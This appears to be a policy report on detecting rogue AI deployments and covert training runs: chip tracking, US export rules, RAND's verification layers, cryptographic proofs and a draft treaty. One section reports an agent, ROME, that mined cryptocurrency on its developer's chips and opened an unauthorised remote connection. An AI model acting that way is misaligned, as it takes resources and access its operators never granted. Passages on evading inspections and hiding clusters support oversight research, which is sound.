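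Rahman and Tajdari call their readings privacy-preserving because the readings contain no text, code or weights. But finer measurements can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used physical traces to recover a model's design and weights, and even what users had typed. A regulator should therefore collect the coarsest readings that work. Results so far suggest these can be quite coarse. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded 10 million readings a second but lost little accuracy when they kept only one in 256.

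### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

An alarm unrelated to AI can also lead staff to a misbehaving agent. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happened during work on ROME, an AI agent model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Something on the servers was trying to reach internal parts of the network, and some of the traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing calculations. The team first suspected a faulty network setting or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs.

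Staff then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with periods when the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that the agent had started the relevant actions itself. It had used some of the team's chips for mining and had opened a remote-access connection to a computer outside the company. It had not been instructed to do either. *Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning and calls it an "instrumental" side effect, meaning that the agent did these things to achieve some other end.

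The firewall could show only that unusual traffic was leaving the servers. Without the model's logs, the team might have kept looking for a human intruder. The logs do not establish why the agent sought money or computing power, and the paper doesn't give amounts, dates or duration, or identify the outside computer. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment.

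Even which model did the mining is slightly uncertain. A commenter on *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the account appears in the paper's section on preparing data, not the one on training ROME. An earlier model that the team used to generate examples might have done it. The paper does say that the behaviour arose during reinforcement learning, so this doubt concerns one detail and is less serious than the fact that all the evidence comes from the developer.

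Alibaba could solve the case because it had both the firewall alerts and the model's logs. If an independent company had rented the servers, the cloud provider would have had the alerts and the customer the logs, and one would have had to contact the other, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did in July 2026.

Alibaba also had a motive to investigate, because the mining used chips it was paying for and exposed it to legal trouble. An owner who knowingly hosts a rogue deployment would have no such motive and could ignore the alerts, delete them or change the firewall's rules. If the owner is training a forbidden model, there may be no alert, because the machines are doing what the owner intends. Detection then depends on a record that somebody else controls, such as a meter on the electricity supply.

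### Identity checks in American law

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could assist malicious hacking. Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the identity check would have applied to rentals of any size, including a student abroad renting a single machine. It would also have affected Americans, because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them.

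A rule the department issued in November 2026 takes a different approach, regulating large amounts of compute through the sale of chips. American rules already restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but these companies could apparently still rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

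Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives a covered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power. Covered companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in any of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's calculation that the limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A customer cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several linked data centres, because the rule counts them together.

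The supplier must ask whether the data centre's customers include any of these companies and keep records of the answers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if the data centre refuses to say, the law presumes the supplier knew of a prohibited use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives a slightly milder reading, in which a refusal is a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before the sale can go ahead. Under either reading, a cautious supplier will probably ask for more information than the rule requires.

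The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the department is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had earlier advised companies that export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, and had asked Congress for a law letting it regulate such rentals. A court could conclude that the department needed that law to issue the rule.

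The rule has an obvious gap for finding rogue AI, because it screens customers by where their owners are and not by what the customers are doing. A criminal group in Ohio could rent 5,000 chips without triggering it. The rule also depends on honest answers about ownership, so a company that hides its parent behind other firms may pass, even though suppliers must look beyond the direct customer.

### Finding out where a chip is

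Customer checks do not help if smugglers move the chips to a place where nobody asks for names. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would address this by checking where chips are after their sale. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one method. A server at a known location sends a signal to the chip, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Since the signal cannot travel faster than light, the time until the reply arrives limits how far away the chip can be:

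distance ≤ *v* × *t* / 2,

where *t* is the time for the round trip and *v* is the speed of the signal. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away along the cable.

The test can confirm that a chip is near the server, but it cannot prove that a chip has gone missing, because a congested network also delays the reply. A slow reply therefore justifies a visit but not an accusation. Because the test checks only location, it exposes almost nothing about the people who use the chip, but it also does not reveal a covert training run at an approved address.

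The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), that version did not force manufacturers to build in location tracking or a remote off-switch, and let them count existing security practices towards compliance. The Senate then included the bill in its annual defence legislation. Eastland reported on 4 December 2026, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the last lawmaker whose approval was necessary had agreed to keep it in the final package. The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed the defence package every year for half a century. According to Eastland, the text would have the Commerce Department require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The "or" might allow a manufacturer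 to comply with software and leave the chip itself unchanged.

Nvidia had opposed compulsory chip tracking, and an industry group it belongs to called the idea untested and possibly infeasible. The company insists that its chips contain no remote off-switch or physical tracker. But in December 2025 it presented software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that can show where its chips are. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged the software unlikely to stop smuggling because data-centre operators could decline to install it.

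Nvidia has since made the software harder to decline. By early November 2026, new cloud partners in Southeast Asia had to use it to qualify for official partner status. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install it. The software is supposed to let customers prove to American inspectors which chips they have and where. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also inspect sites in person. The article adds that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusal. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the company also has not set out a timetable or explained exactly how an audit will verify a location.

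The change weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for chips whose owners cooperate. The evidence is less encouraging when owners don't cooperate. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) describes an American criminal case involving an intermediary accused of buying about $2.5 billion of servers. Prosecutors allege that about $510 million of equipment went to China within a few weeks in 2025 and that those involved deceived inspectors. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

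Fleet Intelligence also records power draw, temperature and how hard each chip is working. Rahman and Tajdari used much the same readings to infer whether a chip was training a model. Nobody has reported that Nvidia uses them this way. But with one more program, software that a company installs to locate its chips could also show when it trains a model and for how long. A regulator might welcome that, while a company might see it as losing a trade secret. This would be a clear case of function creep, and contracts or laws could prevent it by limiting in advance what the software may send and how long Nvidia may keep the data.

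### Anonymity, small customers and foreign control

For individuals, the most serious harm from identity checks is losing the ability to rent computers anonymously. A dissident might rent a machine to host a banned newspaper, or to run a private chatbot whose questions no company can read. If the provider has to record a passport number, a government may obtain it with a court order or a threat, and a thief may break in and steal it. Small-scale researchers, meanwhile, may lack the company documents that a provider asks for, and a provider that fears penalties may find it cheaper to turn them away than to investigate them.

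A threshold avoids most of this harm. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the 750 chips in the November rule would cost about $13 million a year. Nearly all customers who can spend that much are companies, universities or government bodies that already sign contracts in their own names, so checking them takes away little anonymity that anyone was relying on.

But a threshold also gives customers a reason to split their work across accounts, as people split bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. A customer could open 94 accounts with 8 chips each instead of one account with 750. Scher and Thiergart advise inspectors to assume that all of a provider's customers might be a single coordinated actor. Taken literally, that advice would justify identifying every customer, which would end the exemption for small ones.

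Monitoring traffic volume is less intrusive. Chips that train one model together must constantly exchange results, so a provider could look for small accounts whose machines send each other unusually large amounts of data, and ask only those customers who they are. This works less well if a customer splits the work between providers, since each sees only its own part. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument that such splitting is still detectable, but detecting it requires every provider to recognise training on its own machines.

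Location checks hardly affect individuals, but they make foreign companies and governments dependent on the United States. A neocloud in Malaysia or France will have to run software that sends data to an American company's service, and American officials will be able to audit the result. Jacobs says the software cannot switch the chips off, but customers abroad may still worry that a later version could, or that Washington will use every chip's location for purposes unrelated to smuggling. Some buyers might choose chips from other countries instead, which would carry no American location check.

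Governments could instead keep such records themselves. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose how many AI chips they import and how much power they use, The Vanguard USA reports. These figures would show whether a site has enough chips and electricity for a large training run, without revealing anything about individual users. Outsiders could make little use of them if the Malaysian government kept them secret.

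## RAND's six-layer scheme for catching secret large training runs

A government that knows how many chips a site has can work out what the owner could train there, but not what the owner is training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed inspecting a random sample of the chips to find out. (Chinchilla is a language model made by the AI company DeepMind.) *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) drew on this and other proposals to outline a much broader scheme with six layers of checks. RAND, an American research organisation, published it as a working paper before formal peer review.

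Both proposals are harder to carry out than a cloud provider's checks on a customer because they are meant to work between rival states. Inspectors have to allow for the possibility that a government is helping its own companies hide a training run.

### Shavit's chip inspections

In Shavit's scheme, software built into each chip occasionally saves a trace of the weights in the chip's memory. The owner keeps a record of every training run, detailed enough to show how the weights were produced. Governments track the supply of chips so that nobody can collect a large number of chips that aren't on the inspectors' list.

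An inspector picks chips from the list at random and reads their traces. The owner must present a training record for each trace that leads to the same weights, and the inspector repeats parts of the training to check the record. A trace that matches no record is evidence that the owner hid a run.

Suppose that a share *p* of all chips took part in a secret run and that inspectors examine *n* chips at random. The probability that they find at least one of those chips is

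P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1 percent of the chips took part in the secret run, inspectors who sample 459 chips have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If 0.1 percent took part, they need about 4,600 samples for the same chance. These numbers do not depend on the total number of chips, so at a 1 percent share, 459 samples are enough for a stock of 100,000 chips or 10 million.

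But a run of a given size takes up a smaller share as the total number of chips grows. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. A secret run on 4,000 of them would use 0.1 percent. If the stock grew to 20 million, the same run would use 0.02 percent, and inspectors would need about 23,000 samples.

The calculation assumes that the logs have not been falsified, that the list of chips is complete, and that every chip in the secret run holds a usable trace. If only one in ten does, inspectors need ten times as many samples. They cannot select a chip that is missing from the list, however many samples they take.

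The formula gives the chance of missing a violation but not the rate of false positives. An honest owner may be unable to repeat a training run exactly, because results can vary with the type of chip and with small random differences in hardware behavior. An inspector who demanded a perfect match would accuse innocent companies, but one who allowed large differences would make cheating easier to hide. Baker and colleagues report that in some training experiments the random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

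A dishonest owner might also invent a training record that ends in the right weights. To guard against this, researchers have proposed making the owner start from random weights and use the training data in a random order, with random numbers that the owner cannot choose. They have also proposed that inspectors check that the model has memorised its most recent training data best, as genuinely trained models do. Baker and colleagues consider these defences powerful but point out that there have been few experimental tests and that nobody has ruled out new kinds of forgery.

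### Four claims to check

Baker and colleagues would require companies and governments to declare which large clusters of chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then check four claims:

- The declared work took place as the owner described it.
- The declared work complied with the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large jobs.
- No large undeclared clusters exist, including chips that one owner has spread over many places.

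If all four claims are true, nobody has broken the rules on a large scale. But a violator can exploit any one of them that inspectors check poorly. If inspectors had a 95 percent chance of catching a violation of any of the first three claims but only a 40 percent chance of finding a hidden cluster, a sensible violator would build a hidden cluster and would be caught about 40 percent of the time.

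In this scheme, a layer is a set of similar methods that could check all four claims without help from other layers. Using several layers makes up for weaknesses in each. Three independent layers that each had a 60 percent chance of catching a violation would together have a 94 percent chance. Real layers would do less well because they can fail for the same reason. For example, a government that frightens its engineers makes both whistleblowing and interviews less reliable.

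The check for undeclared work on declared clusters could also reveal a rogue deployment. If an AI system used its developer's chips for its own purposes, the computation would be missing from the declarations whether or not the company knew about it. However, the job would have to be very large, and the mining that Alibaba traced to its own agent would probably be too small to notice.

### What the six layers can see

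| Layer | What it lets inspectors check | What stays confidential | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the programs, data and models that a chip ran | Models and data, if the inspector receives only a pass or fail | Chips that can resist a hostile state; software that recognises disguised models |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips or servers exchange | The samples, if only jointly secured computers analyse them | Taps for the fastest links; a way to show that a cluster ran only the declared program |
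| Analog sensors and partial re-running | Power use and similar readings; whether declared results are reproducible | The re-run work, on the same condition | Good estimates of computation from power; reliable tests for forged records |
| Whistleblowers | What staff choose to report | Matters outside a narrow list of questions | Proof that staff would speak up against their own state |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff members' accounts | Matters outside a narrow list of questions | A dependable way to recognise coordinated lies |
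| National intelligence agencies | Whatever the agencies manage to collect | Nothing is guaranteed | A way for other countries to check the findings |

Security features in the chips give the most direct view. A chip with secure boot runs only approved system software, and that software could sign a certificate for every job, stating which data and code produced which model. But these features are hard to trust. Researchers with small budgets have broken those of leading companies, and Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were discovered in 2024 in such technologies from Intel and its rival AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

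Network taps are separate devices that copy data as it passes between machines, so owners could add them to existing clusters. They work best close to the chips, but data there moves at around a terabyte a second over proprietary connections, and manufacturers would have to redesign equipment to allow a full set of taps. Taps between servers are easier to install but capture less. Traffic between servers could still fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds, so the devices would have to keep random samples. Analysis of these samples would have to show that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else, which Baker and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

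In early experiments by Rahman and Tajdari and by Gargiulo and Kulp, sensors on the power supply could distinguish training from inference. Baker and colleagues also want inspectors to check that the declared jobs account for nearly all the computation at a site. This is hard because different jobs use anywhere from less than 1 percent to around 90 percent of a chip's capacity, and inspectors can't easily calculate the number of operations from power use. If they could account for all but 5 percent of the computation at a site with 100,000 chips, the remainder would equal the work of 5,000 chips, which is enough for a large secret run.

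Sensors can also show only that a declaration's total is about right, so inspectors would check its accuracy by repeating random parts of the declared work on computers that both sides had secured. They could repeat the training from one saved version of the model to the next, or ask a model some of the same questions again and compare the answers.

The layers that rely on people need little new technology, so governments could introduce them at short notice. Published contributor lists include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The sampling formula used for chips also applies to people. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 percent, compared with 18 percent for a hand-picked team of 20.

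In practice, each person's chance of reporting a secret project is not independent of the others', because a government can choose loyal people and watch them. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards, and regular in-person meetings between inspectors and staff, which would make it harder to silence someone unnoticed. They also expect AI to reduce how many human engineers a secret project needs. As one remedy, they mention requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them, although somebody could remove that training.

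Staff reports would also support the technical layers. Anyone who wants to tamper with chips or install a compromised design needs help from people who know about it, which adds potential witnesses even if those people never work on the AI itself.

### Commitments by hash

The technical layers depend on ways to check information without revealing it, because no developer wants to give its weights to a rival state and a cautious government would not want inspectors to leave with a dangerous model.

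The simplest one uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same one. A company can give an inspector the hash of a model, which is called a commitment, and keep the model to itself. If the inspector later asks to check the model, the company cannot substitute another, because the hash would not match. Computing a hash takes little computation, but a matching hash proves only that the file has not changed, not that it was genuine to begin with.

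*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies commitments to all the data that enters or leaves a data centre. The proposed device would hash the traffic on every cable to the outside world and send the inspector only the hashes, while the company stored the traffic itself. The inspector could later choose hashes at random, and the company would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the inspector. By the same sampling formula, 3,200 of these random checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing a company that had misreported 0.1 percent of its records.

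Each side could watch the device without trusting the other's processors. Passive splitters divide the light in a fibre-optic cable, so the company could confirm that only hashes went to the inspector, and the inspector could confirm that nobody had changed them.

The design still needs a physical test. Cankaya and colleagues' simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. They point to existing equipment that already processes traffic at such speeds, and they expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

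Faster equipment would also not fix some limitations. Inspectors cannot yet perfectly reproduce the variation in AI models' output, which leaves room to hide data in it. In the worst case Cankaya and colleagues calculate, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The device also cannot detect secret work whose results stay inside the building, and it is useless if the building has another connection that inspectors do not know about.

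The inspector would learn very little about the public from this arrangement, but the company would have to store its traffic for as long as the agreement required, even if it would otherwise have deleted it. For a chatbot service, that traffic includes users' questions and the model's answers. A court could demand these records, and a thief could steal them. A short storage period would reduce the danger but give inspectors less time to request the records.

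### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses protected hardware to let two parties run a test on information that neither wants to show the other. A developer could supply an encrypted model, and an inspector could supply encrypted test questions. Both would first examine the program that runs the test. The hardware would then run that program, keep the model and the questions hidden, and sign the result. If the result is only "pass" or "fail", the inspector has almost no opportunity to extract secrets.

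The UK AI Security Institute has already used this kind of protected hardware in a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy organisation OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the hardware as fast. But anyone who relies on it has to trust the company that made the chip, and Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions.

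Some inspections would need more judgement than a fixed test allows, because what to check next depends on what has been found so far. Human inspectors can do this but may remember what they saw. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually do these inspections, since their memory can be erased afterwards, but consider it unclear when agents will be reliable enough.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

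A zero-knowledge proof lets an inspector verify mathematically that a particular computation was done correctly, without having to trust the chip maker or see the weights and data. A company could prove, for instance, that it trained a model on a certain dataset using a certain procedure, and anybody could check the proof.

To produce a proof, the company's program first writes the computation as a very long list of equations and commits to every value in them, including intermediate results. It then has to answer random challenges about those values, which a company that had cheated would almost certainly fail.

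Most of an AI model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a sum of many products. A method called sumcheck lets an inspector check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n rounds, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round, the inspector sends a random number and the company's program replies with a short formula that must agree with its earlier answers. The inspector does very little work, but the program has to go through all the remaining terms in every round.

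As a result, proofs take little computation to check but a great deal to make. *VeriLoRA* (2025) measured how long proofs take for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, with a method that changes only a small added part. Proving one step took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion, though each step used only one training example. Committing to the weights took another 156 to 554 seconds. Xia and colleagues estimate that a proof takes about 1,000 times as much computation as the step itself. If the same ratio held for a full 100-day training run, proving every step on the same machines would take about 270 years.

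Part of the reason is that AI chips are built for quick, approximate arithmetic, while proofs need exact calculations with numbers that can be 256 bits long. The proof must also cover every intermediate value. For a model with 7 billion weights, proving one fine-tuning step uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The program can do this on one chip only because it works through the model layer by layer.

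Inspectors could avoid most of this computation by asking for proofs of only a random sample of steps, chosen after the company had committed to all of them. At the slowest rate in *VeriLoRA*, 459 proofs would take about 32 hours. If 1 percent of the steps in the record were false, a sample of that size would have a 99 percent chance of exposing it. However, the steps in a frontier training run are far larger than those in *VeriLoRA*, and a sample may miss false steps if there are only a few.

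A newer prototype, *zkLLMPoT* (2026), certifies that the finished model reaches a claimed level of performance on inputs chosen by an auditor. It does not prove the training steps, so longer training does not make the proof more work. Xia and colleagues report that, for a model with 13 billion weights, proving the parts of the computation that the system covers took 131 seconds and checking took less than half a second. The benchmark used artificial numbers as inputs. The certificate is also weaker evidence than a proof of the training steps, because it shows how well a model performs but not which data or procedure produced it.

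The time needed to prove a model's output may fall quickly. Xia and colleagues also list a company's claim that it can prove the output of a model with 31 billion weights at 53 tokens a second on one chip. That is about 20 times faster per token than an older system with a smaller model, but the two figures are not directly comparable, and the claim comes from a blog post without peer review.

Even a free and perfect proof would not solve the main problem of covert training, because a company can prove that it trained one model correctly and still have trained another in secret. Proofs help inspectors check declared work, but they need a complete account of the chips to find undeclared work.

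### The search for hidden data centres

Inspecting known sites cannot reveal an undeclared data centre. To find one, Baker and colleagues mainly propose tracking chips from the factory until their destruction by checking the locations and owners of a random sample. Cameras, hard-to-copy identification marks and the remote location checks in the Chip Security Act could help. People who own only a few chips might be exempt. Chips sold before the tracking began are a problem because inspectors would have to reconstruct where they went.

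According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, governments could be using ordinary satellite images within a year to detect the construction of data centres and power plants. But the images are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind, and may not distinguish it from a factory, except perhaps by its cooling equipment. Infrared images can also show that a building stays at nearly the same temperature all day, as data centres do because their chips run constantly, but a large computing centre that trains no AI would look much the same.

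Monitoring power use also works less well for smaller sites. A thousand H100 chips and the equipment around them need roughly 1 megawatt, so a site with 100,000 chips needs about 100 megawatts and should be conspicuous on an electricity grid. A site with 5,000 chips needs about 5 megawatts, which a factory might also use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that earlier research had not established the size below which detection stops working. Current methods can find a large data centre, but it is unclear whether they could find a facility the size of a single rack.

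The owner of a hidden site could also generate electricity there, so no utility would have a record of it. Baker and colleagues prefer to account for chips partly because electricity has so many other uses. A search of electricity records would cover many homes and businesses that have nothing to do with AI, while a search for advanced chips would cover mostly their makers, dealers and owners.

Data centres need specialised equipment besides chips, and suppliers keep records of the orders and payments for it. Auditors could compare these records with the sites a company has declared. A company can forge documents, but it then needs employees and suppliers to support the story, and any of them might report it. Inspectors could also visit declared sites during construction to look for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities.

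*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site for a training run on the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips is technically possible, but only under demanding conditions. Such a site is easiest to detect during construction, because few companies make the necessary pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. It is much harder to detect once it is running, though maintenance might reveal it and underwater microphones could help. According to the paper, underground sites are a more practical way to evade a treaty because their hardware is much easier to maintain. Intelligence agencies already have methods for detecting underground construction.

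Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, supplier information and audits only as supplements to the six layers, because a determined state could get around each of them. These supplements also help indirectly, since hiding a site from satellites takes more money and people, which increases the chance that a whistleblower or an intelligence agency will learn of it.

These searches each expose less about private life than reading messages would, but they do intrude on businesses. A building that looks suspicious from above may turn out to be a cold-storage warehouse or a cryptocurrency mine. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to unclear evidence in stages, first asking for an explanation and then opening a focused investigation. More intrusive checks, temporary shutdowns and partial penalties would come only after that.

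### Lie detectors, licences and spies

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could itself do harm by exposing secrets, holding back innovation and concentrating information and power among the inspectors.

The danger of concentrated power is greatest with chips or servers that block forbidden work. Manufacturers could design a chip to slow down unless the inspector regularly renewed its licence, so a hidden data centre would soon become useless. But whoever issued the licences could also cripple another country's lawful AI industry. Baker and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. They also describe a milder version in which the inspector sees every licence request but cannot refuse one. This would remove the power to switch off chips, although the inspector would still know where every licensed chip was in use.

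Devices that inspectors install could spy on a company or sabotage its equipment. To guard against this, both sides would use the same simple, published design. The company would take apart a random sample of the devices to check that they matched the design, and would physically limit what they could transmit.

Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because of the potential for abuse, and leave such technology off their list of research problems. This is sensible. Inspectors would want to question a few hundred engineers about their training runs, but a police force could use the same technology to question anyone about religion or political loyalty.

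The guardrails cover intelligence agencies much less thoroughly. Baker and colleagues advise against letting an international inspectorate spy, because that would create new risks for the states involved, and rely instead on national agencies that already spy. But encrypting the results of an inspection does not restrain an agency that intercepts phone calls. An agency that suspects a secret project may have to search many people's communications before it knows who is involved. Of the six layers, intelligence gathering comes closest to the general surveillance that Bostrom describes, and it matters most when the owners of a hidden site do not cooperate.

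The technical layers are also open to function creep. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could use the same equipment to test many different rules, since they would always need to identify which models, data and code a company used. Their examples include tests for dangerous capabilities and international norms on truthfulness and individual rights. A government could use the same system to check that no chatbot criticises its leader. Hashes and zero-knowledge proofs would not prevent this, because they limit what an inspector learns about a company, not which rules a government can enforce.

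The weight given to privacy also depends on who chooses the methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) ranks 28 methods by informally assessing their benefits and drawbacks, and counts privacy concerns among the drawbacks. This makes the loss of privacy visible, but if privacy is only one drawback among several, a sufficiently effective method can justify any loss of it. A legal right to privacy would rule out some methods however well they worked.

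### Why the scheme covers only thousands of chips

In their working paper, Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. For example, 5,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would carry out about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent of capacity. The researchers suggest that an even higher threshold, such as hundreds of thousands of chips, may be practical.

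The limit exists partly because small violations fall within the error margins of power readings and random samples. It also protects civil liberties, since checking small amounts of compute would mean intruding on smaller clusters and even on consumer hardware. Baker and colleagues write that the restriction "could be seen as a feature" because it limits government overreach. Shavit similarly designed the chip inspections to leave personal computers alone.

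This strongly protects people who run AI on their own machines. A student with one chip, a newspaper with a private chatbot and a university department with a hundred chips would have nothing to declare. The scheme would leave out almost everyone the freedom tag would film.

The limit gives less protection to people who use a large company's chatbot, because the company's declarations would include data about how its models are used, which may contain users' conversations. Their privacy would depend on the hashes, protected hardware and other methods that keep inspectors from reading the data. Baker and colleagues say that many of the scheme's technologies still need to be built or tested against attack.

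The limit to large training runs is easier to change for some layers than for others. Power sensors are too imprecise to monitor small jobs. Network taps and security features in chips can monitor individual programs, and Baker and colleagues think these two layers might be able to enforce rules on small deployments too. With that equipment in place, a government could extend the monitoring to smaller users by lowering the legal size threshold.

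Because of this safeguard, the scheme, like Egan and Heim's customer checks, would miss a lone agent or a stolen model on a few rented machines. Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run only on a small scale.

A fixed limit would also become less effective over time, because better chips and more efficient training methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. Baker and colleagues think it is probably impossible to prevent violations at any given capability level indefinitely. They would use verification to oversee the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities become widely available. If defenders needed more time, governments could slow the growth of computing power by restricting chip manufacturing and sales, which Baker and colleagues describe as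 costly.

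## A draft treaty that extends monitoring to small chip clusters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted a treaty with a limit of 16 chips, much lower than the RAND scheme's. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt the treaty.

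The draft treaty is meant to prevent the training of dangerous models, not to find rogue AI deployments. Someone who ran a leaked model on ten chips would normally break none of its rules. But the draft shows how far monitoring might have to reach if governments wanted to stop anyone from acquiring a particular capability.

### Limits on training and on clusters

The draft measures clusters in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Its rules apply to any group of chips totaling more than 16 units if the chips are in one place, share a fast network or work on a task together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

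| Activity | Limit | Time to reach it with 16 H100s | Above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | 10^22 FLOP | 7.3 days | Advance report, and approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Further training of a finished model | 10^23 FLOP | 73 days | Banned |
| Training a model | 10^24 FLOP | 2 years | Banned |
| Owning AI chips | 16 H100-equivalents | Not applicable | Registration, and a move to a monitored facility if necessary |

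The lowest training limit is 10^22 FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the 10^26 FLOP at which the former US executive order required a report. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the 10^24 FLOP limit by mid-2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that the limits should be this low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because training methods will improve before any treaty takes effect.

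A developer who needed approval would have to show inspectors all the training code and data, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Training data can include medical or banking records. The inspectors' access would be logged and supervised, and they would be forbidden to take data away, but the draft does not require anyone to remove personal details before the inspectors see the data.

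Owners would have to register the location, type and serial numbers of their chips within 120 days. They would still own the chips and could use them remotely, but clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would have to move into larger monitored buildings. According to an appendix, the authorities can expect to need two years to track down clusters of 16 to 100 chips, so the 120-day deadline looks unrealistic for the smallest owners.

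### Inspections and intelligence gathering

Finding small clusters takes different methods from finding large ones. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful for locating 10,000 H100s, somewhat useful for 1,000 and no help for 100. For police looking for 16 chips in their own country, the highest-rated methods are compulsory reporting, payments to owners who hand over chips, sting operations and black-market monitoring. For a single H100, they give no method a rating and list the expected date of registration as "never". A lower limit would therefore shift detection from satellite images to methods such as stings in which undercover officers pose as chip dealers.

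Any country in the coalition could ask for a challenge inspection, a search of a suspected site at short notice. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. No country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. However, each inspection would need unanimous approval from an executive council. The United States and China would be its only members at first, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

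That makes national intelligence agencies more important. Both countries would run their own verification programmes, and the treaty's technical body would have to pass on everything it received, unfiltered. Members would also promise not to interfere with one another's "national technical means" of verification, a phrase from Cold War arms treaties. The draft uses it to cover cyber operations and signals intelligence as well as satellites. These methods must comply with international law, but intercepting traffic from a data centre will reveal far more about people's private lives than photographing a missile silo.

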